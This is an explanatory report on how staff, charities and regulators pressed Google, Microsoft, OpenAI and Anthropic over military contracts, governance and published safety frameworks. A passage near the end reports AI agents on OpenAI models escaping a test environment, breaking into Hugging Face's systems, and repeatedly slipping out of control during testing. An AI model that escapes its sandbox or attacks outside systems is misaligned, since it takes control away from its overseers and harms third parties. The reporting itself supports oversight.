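Turner had left by July. A Google director resigned in June over the same contracts, and *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) quotes the director calling the decision "unavoidable". Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, stopped work the day after the April announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. The BBC spoke that month to several DeepMind workers who had just resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Despite these departures, Google had not given up the contract by late October.

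### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

Microsoft faced a staff campaign in the same period and did give up some business. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, wanted the company to end its work for the Israeli military. (Azure is Microsoft's cloud-computing service.) In May 2025, after internal and outside reviews, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

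On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Other press reports identified the unit as Unit 8200, which gathers signals intelligence. Nine days later Microsoft ordered a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling. Protests at Microsoft's headquarters were also growing. FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest* reported 25 arrests in eight days, seven of them after a group barricaded itself in the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel* reported that the company had dismissed four employees by the end of August.

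On 25 September, Smith (2025) told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for the unit. The review had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so Smith could present the decision as enforcing an existing rule.

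Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final account of the affair, lists what the company still supplies to Israel's defence ministry: software, professional services, cloud and AI services including translation, and help with cybersecurity. The cut may not have interrupted the surveillance much. GeekWire cites the *Guardian*'s sources as saying that Unit 8200 had moved its data out in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

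No Azure for Apartheid says its pressure brought results at Microsoft, but complains that the company still supplies the Israeli military. The order of events suggests that the press had more influence on the September decision. A review that followed months of staff protest found nothing, and Microsoft only found something in a second review, prompted by a newspaper investigation. Smith thanked the *Guardian* and said its sources had information Microsoft could not get without looking at a customer's files. Staff may still have contributed to that investigation, because it drew on leaked documents and employees are the most likely source of the leaks. Smith also opened his memo by acknowledging that many staff cared about the subject, and investors had filed a proposal asking for a report on the company's human rights checks.

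The effects went beyond one customer's storage. The head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into its dealings with the defence ministry. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties* reports that the ministry expected to renew its main contracts on a smaller scale and had moved some systems to Amazon and Google. Microsoft also opened a channel for employees to report misuse of its technology anonymously, and promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts. Apart from the channel, much of what Microsoft described was still in preparation at the time. Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers ever examined what the military had stored, which The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) describes as a major gap.

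Google and Amazon made no comparable move. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked both companies how they were keeping their human rights promises and says neither gave a substantive answer.

### When employees have leverage

Employees have leverage when ignoring them would hurt the company more than giving in. The harm from ignoring them depends on how hard they are to replace, how many act together, and how much bad publicity they can create. The harm from giving in depends mostly on the customer. Between 2018 and 2026, Google came to have less to lose from ignoring its staff and more to lose from giving in to them.

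Laura Nolan blames the labour market for much of the decline. Technology companies have laid off large numbers of people, and many managers hope that AI will replace some of their engineers, so a threat to resign worries them less than it did. But Google began seeking Pentagon work again in 2021, when technology companies were hiring rapidly, and its first mass layoffs, of about 12,000 people, came in January 2023. A weak labour market therefore can't explain why Google returned to military work, though it may help to explain why staff could not stop it later. Some of the protesters in 2026 were also hard to replace. DeepMind's researchers are among the most sought-after workers in the industry, and Google signed over their objections.

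Management clearly became less tolerant of dissent, and the dismissals of 2024 showed employees that they could be fired for a sit-in. Nearly 5 percent of the workforce signed the Maven petition. About a thousand people signed the 2026 letter, roughly half of 1 percent of a workforce that had more than doubled. Fear probably explains some of that drop, but so does ignorance. A DeepMind researcher told *Fortune* that many colleagues did not know about the letter, or even the contract, because Google never clearly announced that it was negotiating one. The old mailing lists were also gone, so the news had fewer ways to spread.

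A company can punish the people making a demand and still meet part of it, particularly when someone else has produced evidence that it can't easily dismiss. Microsoft fired protesters in August 2025 and cut off services to Unit 8200 in September, which is evidence against treating firings as decisive.

The change in government demand explains the most. In 2018 Google could leave Maven by letting a small contract expire, with no obvious penalty. By 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI across its whole organisation and was willing to punish a refusal. When Anthropic insisted on keeping contractual bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so by refusing, Google would have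 given up the business to its competitors. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

This explanation is incomplete, since Anthropic faced the same demand and refused. What a company's leaders want also matters. Google's leaders dropped the weapons pledge a year before the government punished Anthropic, so they can't have done it for fear of the same treatment. In 2018 staff had asked them to drop a contract that at least some managers found embarrassing, but by 2026 staff were asking them to abandon a policy the leaders had chosen.

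There was also less publicity the second time. OpenAI reopened parts of its Pentagon deal after an outcry from customers and staff. Google's deal drew much less attention, even though Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, judged its terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. That fits King's finding that companies concede more often to boycotts with heavy press coverage. One company's history can't show how much each cause contributed, because they all changed within the same eight years.

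The 2026 contract also makes the next staff campaign harder. Microsoft could switch off services because its terms prohibited mass surveillance and because leaked documents suggested that a customer was doing it. According to Turner, Google has accepted that it can't veto lawful uses of its models. Its engineers will also rarely learn what happens on a classified network, so they will have little to leak.

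## Former staff, charities and attorneys general against OpenAI, 2024 to 2025

Until May 2024, many former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. That year, former staff and the press forced OpenAI to withdraw the exit agreements that created this risk. In 2025, former staff and charities asked two state attorneys general to keep OpenAI under the control of its nonprofit parent, and OpenAI dropped the part of its restructuring plan that would have ended that control.

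### Silence in exchange for shares

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Such units vest as employees stay at the company, and vested units normally belong to the employee for good. But OpenAI's documents let it cancel former employees' vested units unless they signed a release within 60 days of leaving. The exit agreement it gave them included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and another not to reveal that the agreement existed.

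OpenAI could also apply pressure in a less obvious way, by deciding who could sell their units. The shares had no public market, so staff could cash in their units only at sales that the company organised. A former employee might keep the units and never be able to sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost his family about 85 percent of its wealth. On 17 May the news site Vox published the terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature. The signature doesn't prove that he had read the provisions, but it weakened his claim that he had not known about them.

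Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, and removed that promise from its standard exit paperwork. In June, after more press reports, it said former staff could take part in share sales on the same terms as current staff. They still had to protect confidential information. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting problems to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected such reports.

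This was a real change, and former employees could test it by criticising the company. Altman said that OpenAI had started revising its exit paperwork about a month earlier, around the time Kokotajlo refused to sign. But OpenAI did not release former employees from the terms until Vox had published them, so publicity very probably caused that release. Anthropic, which had not faced the same scandal, said in July that it was removing similar clauses from its severance agreements.

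### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

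They asked AI companies to stop using contracts or threats to equity to prevent criticism about risks. They wanted staff to have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to let staff raise these concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Their boldest demand was that companies not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

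No leading developer is known to have accepted the whole list. OpenAI had largely conceded the point about contracts twelve days earlier. It pointed to an anonymous hotline it already ran, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. Neither provided an independent channel in the signatories' sense, because OpenAI controlled both.

California met more of the demand through SB 53, an AI safety law enacted in September 2025. It protects employees who work on the most serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. It does not give employees a general right to disclose confidential information to the public. The letter may have helped win these protections, but California legislators had put whistleblower clauses into an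 earlier AI bill before the letter appeared.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money, but kept it under the nonprofit board's control and capped investors' returns. The board used that control in November 2023 to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after staff and investors revolted.

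In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its wealth on causes such as health and education, but it would no longer control the company. Investors had strong reasons to want a restructuring, and SoftBank, the Japanese company that led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, could halve that sum if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

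A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. Outsiders who think it has failed to do so usually can't sue, because its beneficiaries are the public at large. State attorneys general enforce the rule instead. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because it was incorporated there, and California's did because the nonprofit operated and held assets there. Either could have asked a court to block the restructuring. If the campaigners could persuade these two elected officials, they didn't need to frighten OpenAI's customers or investors.

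In April 2025 labour leaders and charities petitioned the attorneys general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month, Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, and nine other former employees wrote to ask them to block the company's for-profit conversion (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*). The economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, all Nobel laureates, backed the letter. Hedley said he was ultimately worried about who would own and control the technology.

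Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now ran a rival, was already suing the company, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose. ABC News quoted Hinton as saying he was glad of an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk" to hold OpenAI to its mission. Some of the other signatories supported Musk's lawsuit.

### OpenAI reverses course

On 5 May 2025, about two weeks after the former employees' letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said OpenAI made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. OpenAI had reason to flatter officials who could still sue it, but Taylor's account fits the legal position. OpenAI could ignore an open letter, but a lawsuit from either state could have delayed the restructuring past its investors' deadline.

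The campaigners did not start the official scrutiny. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had said the previous autumn that she would review any such deal, and the office of Rob Bonta, her Californian counterpart, had asked OpenAI for information late in 2024. Musk's lawsuit also threatened the plan. The letters probably strengthened the position of the attorneys general by showing that people with inside knowledge of the company and no stake in a competitor thought the plan was wrong. It is unknown how much this affected the final decision.

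OpenAI gave up less than the headlines suggested. The campaigners had stopped the nonprofit from losing control, but the restructuring went ahead. OpenAI still turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and abolished the caps on investors' returns. Both changes made its shares more attractive to investors.

### Subpoenas to the critics

While the attorneys general were negotiating, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. Parties to an American lawsuit can serve subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testimony, on people who aren't part of the case. NBC News found that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas in 2025.

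OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small AI policy organisation that supported SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening in August with demands that included his private messages about the bill. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group, for information about its funding and its communications about the restructuring. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said that the group then could not get insurance because of the dispute.

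Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding these groups. OpenAI had some reason to ask about Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. Encode denied taking his money. It is much less clear why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill to defend itself against Musk. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the affair did not look good and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

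Encode kept speaking out after the subpoenas. But a group with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer and spend weeks responding to a subpoena, and a charity will take that into account when deciding whether to join the next campaign. A year after OpenAI freed former employees from contracts that punished criticism, its outside critics could still face this burden.

### The October 2025 conditions

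At the end of October 2025, the two states announced that they would not oppose the restructuring. Jennings issued a statement of no objection with conditions. Bonta's office signed a contract with OpenAI, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025). Bonta claimed in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) that he had secured concessions ensuring that charitable assets served their purpose and safety came first.

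The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, a stake worth $130 billion according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It also holds Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The nonprofit keeps this control only while it holds those shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's control or mission, which gives the attorney general time to go to court.

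On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, whose directors can weigh profit against purpose. The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety question, which the memorandum doesn't define. For instance, a director could treat a launch date as a commercial matter even though an earlier date would shorten testing.

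### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after two leaders of its safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike had complained publicly that safety was losing out to "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. At first the committee could only make recommendations, and Altman was a member. In September he stepped down from it, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The board also gave the committee authority to delay launches until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns, according to Fortune (2024).

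That authority was a year old when the attorneys general wrote it into their conditions. The California Department of Justice memorandum provides that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to require precautions, including halting a release, even if the risk thresholds in OpenAI's published safety framework would allow the release. The company must also sign a contract with the nonprofit that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's safety actions, "consistent with current practice". California was to receive a copy, but the contract is not public.

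The memorandum's rules on membership are looser. They bar only the chair from sitting on the company's board, though he may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. In September 2024 the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that grew out of the former employees' letter, reports that all three were directors of both the nonprofit and the company two years later, and that D'Angelo runs a business that is a major OpenAI customer.

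Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on AI standards for the US government, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he observes the company's board without a vote. His appointment met a condition in both states that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only the nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same requirement, along with advance notice to the attorney general of significant governance changes.

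California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The charities and former employees who campaigned for it are not parties to it. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, and neither side can end it alone. OpenAI must give notice before materially changing the committee's authority, but it doesn't need the state's permission. The attorney general can also insist that the committee keep its power to halt a model, but the memorandum doesn't specify when the committee must use that power. If the committee approved a reckless launch, the attorney general would probably have to argue that its members had breached their duty to the nonprofit's mission, which is much harder to prove.

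The public learned through Musk's lawsuit that the committee had used its power. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee's requests for more information had caused delays at other times, and he recalled no pushback. The jury sided with Altman that month, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

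Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee has some real effect, because he gave it under oath and a delay sets the company back. But he gave no dates or model names in the passage, so both delays could have come before the attorneys general signed anything, which makes the testimony weak evidence about the October 2025 conditions.

No published account up to December 2026 credits the committee with cancelling a release. When OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, its head of safety systems explained the decision. She did not mention the committee in the remarks quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, though it may have taken part in private.

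### Control on paper or a rule with force

Critics of the settlement say that the nonprofit kept formal control of the company but lost most of its real power. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called this control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. After Christiano's appointment, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. If those nine neglected the mission as company directors, they would also make up most of the group with the power to dismiss them.

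*OpenAI Report Card*, a review critics published a year after the deal, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although the company must supply the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. Taylor testified in Musk's case that the nonprofit was a grantmaking organisation and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. Part-time directors without their own staff must rely largely on what the company's managers choose to show them.

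Defenders can answer that the settlement turned a company rule into an enforceable condition. In September 2024 the committee's power rested on a resolution that OpenAI's board could have repealed at its next meeting without telling anyone. A year later a state official had a signed contract and could sue OpenAI if it abolished the committee. Even the campaigners at Not For Private Gain granted part of this. Their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to the charity's mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original plan. Kolter's two delays also weaken Weissman's claim, which he made before the testimony was public.

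Much of the disagreement comes from what each side compares the settlement with. Compared with OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the settlement preserved the nonprofit's power to choose directors and added a rule against weighing profits in safety decisions. Relative to its position before the restructuring, the nonprofit lost the caps on investors' returns and gained some legal protection for powers it already had. Both comparisons are fair, but the campaigners can claim credit only for the difference between what OpenAI proposed and what it accepted.

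The settlement has looked less useful for safety since July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The committee oversees model development, so these decisions fell within its remit, but its power to halt releases is of little use when the damage happens during testing. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

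On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

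No court has yet tested these allegations. But OpenAI had promised Bonta's office quarterly meetings and timely information about its operations, and if his account is right, those meetings did not give him the information he needed about the most serious safety failure in the company's history. Short and Toffel's research on environmental promises suggested that close monitoring matters more than the threat that produced the promise, and a regulator can't monitor a company closely while depending on it for information.

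The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, but not the memorandum. That is presumably because OpenAI had promised to keep a committee, appoint certain directors and hold certain meetings, and could do all of that while running unsafe tests. This is means-ends decoupling if the purpose of the conditions was to make OpenAI develop models safely. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works, under laws that applied to OpenAI before he negotiated with it.

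## Published safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023, and eleven other developers have followed. California, New York and the European Union then wrote rules that depend on these documents. In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop work on a model if it could not make the model safe enough, which many readers had considered the central promise of its framework. At OpenAI, the safety committee can stop a launch even when the company's framework would allow it.

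### Who wanted frameworks, and why

The idea for these frameworks came from outside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed it in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and pitched it to developers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls hoping that a company would hurry to build safeguards once it had publicly said that a dangerous model needed them, because falling short would be embarrassing. He also expected regulators to find it easier to require what companies already did. He says a voluntary pause in AI development was not a core goal.

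In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity, published an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Some safety researchers wanted governments to limit the computing power companies could use. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of them recalls that most of the field's money and talent went instead into tests and conditional promises. Conditional promises appealed to people who disagreed about the danger, because a company could agree to stop at some future point without conceding that it had already reached that point.

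Governments wanted commitments they could announce before legislation was ready. In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed the following year. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

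OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging both. That is plausible, but governments were pressing all three companies at the time, and Google DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's policy.

Google DeepMind's framework appeared a few days before an AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. A few more companies signed later. A signatory that published no framework would break its promise to the British and South Korean governments, though neither could fine it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025)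 reports that twelve companies had published a framework and names six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed.

### From a threshold to a decision

A framework starts with a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

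The company then tests its models to see whether they are near the threshold. In quick tests, it asks the model questions about biology. In slower ones, people attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help.

If a model crosses the threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the framework calls for particular safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers.

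At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and others decide whether the safeguards are good enough for a launch. OpenAI's leaders make that decision with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from the board's safety committee.

Testing has proved to be the weakest part of these frameworks. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a trial finishes, the company has released more powerful models. When tests are inconclusive, the company has to choose what to assume about the risk, usually with a launch date in mind.

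### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure whether the 16 companies had kept the eight White House commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using evidence it had published itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

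The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its security measures. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some of the companies also barely develop their own models, so the commitment to protect model weights was a poor fit for them.

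The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments, and the original text covered only models more powerful than any then available. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether companies had acted because of their promises. They recommend that companies report what they changed.

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "may consider". After weighting, Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and the Emirati company G42 with 24. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18.

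These figures look worse than they are because Stelling and colleagues chose a standard that no AI company was expected to meet. They also calculated that a company copying the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most developers could improve a lot without inventing new provisions.

None of the twelve companies scored as much as 25 percent for stating how much risk it would accept. Almost none described a way to look for unforeseen dangers. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Most kept discretion over important decisions such as pausing, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

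Rankings of this kind depend heavily on what the judges count. Meta scored 21 percent here and Google DeepMind 20, but on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of wider conduct, Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Meta 5. Most of the judges worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped G42, one of the rated companies, write its framework. They disclose this connection and published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

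A low score shows that a company has published little that outsiders can hold it to. The company may still be careful, because its staff may do more than they publish. A high score is weak evidence of good conduct, because a company can ignore a detailed promise or earn marks for a threshold that it has set far too high. Anthropic's leading score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

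The 2026 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about thirty countries, counted twelve companies that had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But it judged that most risk management was still voluntary and that there was little evidence of how well it worked in practice.

### What happened when models reached a threshold

The best evidence that a framework changed a release comes from May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, so it switched on the stricter safeguards its policy required. These safeguards, which Anthropic calls ASL-3, included the classifiers.

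In tests that Anthropic had published a few months earlier, one version of the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers from 86 percent to about 4 percent, but it raised the computing cost of running the model by nearly a quarter. Classifiers also sometimes block harmless questions, which annoys customers.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, believes the company would not have achieved this protection without a policy of this kind. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave staff a reason to insist on it. He is defending his own project, but his account is more believable because he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. No law required the classifiers at the time. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent with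 extra biological safeguards under its own framework, although it had no definite proof that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

Anthropic's record on security is less impressive, because it met its security standard partly by settling on an easier version of it. Eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the change excluded all sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. That may be right, but Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about how much the standard demanded, and that the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available.

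Anthropic had made smaller adjustments before. In a review of its policy's first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other rounds (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The three-day delay hardly matters, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it, but the company judged its own breach and wrote the new rule itself.

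### Rules that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that the company might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

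The reasoning is that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, one company's restraint may protect nobody. Critics answered that the clause lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's conditions reduce that danger, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. When companies measure risk against their competitors, each could weaken its standards and truthfully say that it was only responding to the others. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk this way, and warned that the practice could weaken standards across the whole industry.

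xAI removed its limits without any such clause. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. The final version, published in August 2025, did not. A month earlier xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy's third version, published on 24 February 2026, removed that language. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. The protections it had been expected to need for more powerful models, such as security against state-backed hackers, became recommendations for the whole industry.

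Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. A highly capable model is roughly one that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors building such models have contained the risk. Either kind of evidence would be hard to get in a secretive industry. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

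The company gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Karnofsky says that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that the company could not have met the requirements in that time without pausing, possibly for years. He thinks pausing unilaterally would have been a mistake, since some competitors would have treated it as an opportunity. He also doubts that a policy like this would make any leading developer stop for long.

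He adds that the pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed a line, it might have to stop, so staff were under enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He doesn't believe this led them to make any unreasonable decisions. The pressure on staff is probably his best argument, because a company that is penalised for finding danger has a reason to look less hard. But he is also admitting that Anthropic's safety assessments were under commercial pressure while the company was presenting them to the public as a safeguard.

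The critics mostly objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had chosen careers because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said he had never believed in the policy. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post fairly asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand. Another commenter complained that few people had mentioned that Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, stood to gain financially from the company's success.

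Anthropic answers that its policy had always allowed for exceptions. That is true, but the exception became broader. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both versions put the exception in a footnote. A careful reader in 2023 could reasonably have taken the pledge as nearly unconditional.

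Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favorably. They would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't keep. But they also point out that something was lost, because if Anthropic had stopped work on a model, governments would have had strong evidence that it thought the danger was real. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but says it will launch anyway would not have the same effect.

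The timing supports both sides. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its latest model had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a much higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In November it told potential investors that it had met the higher threshold too. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes the filing as basing this claim on "what we expect from future models" rather than on current ones.

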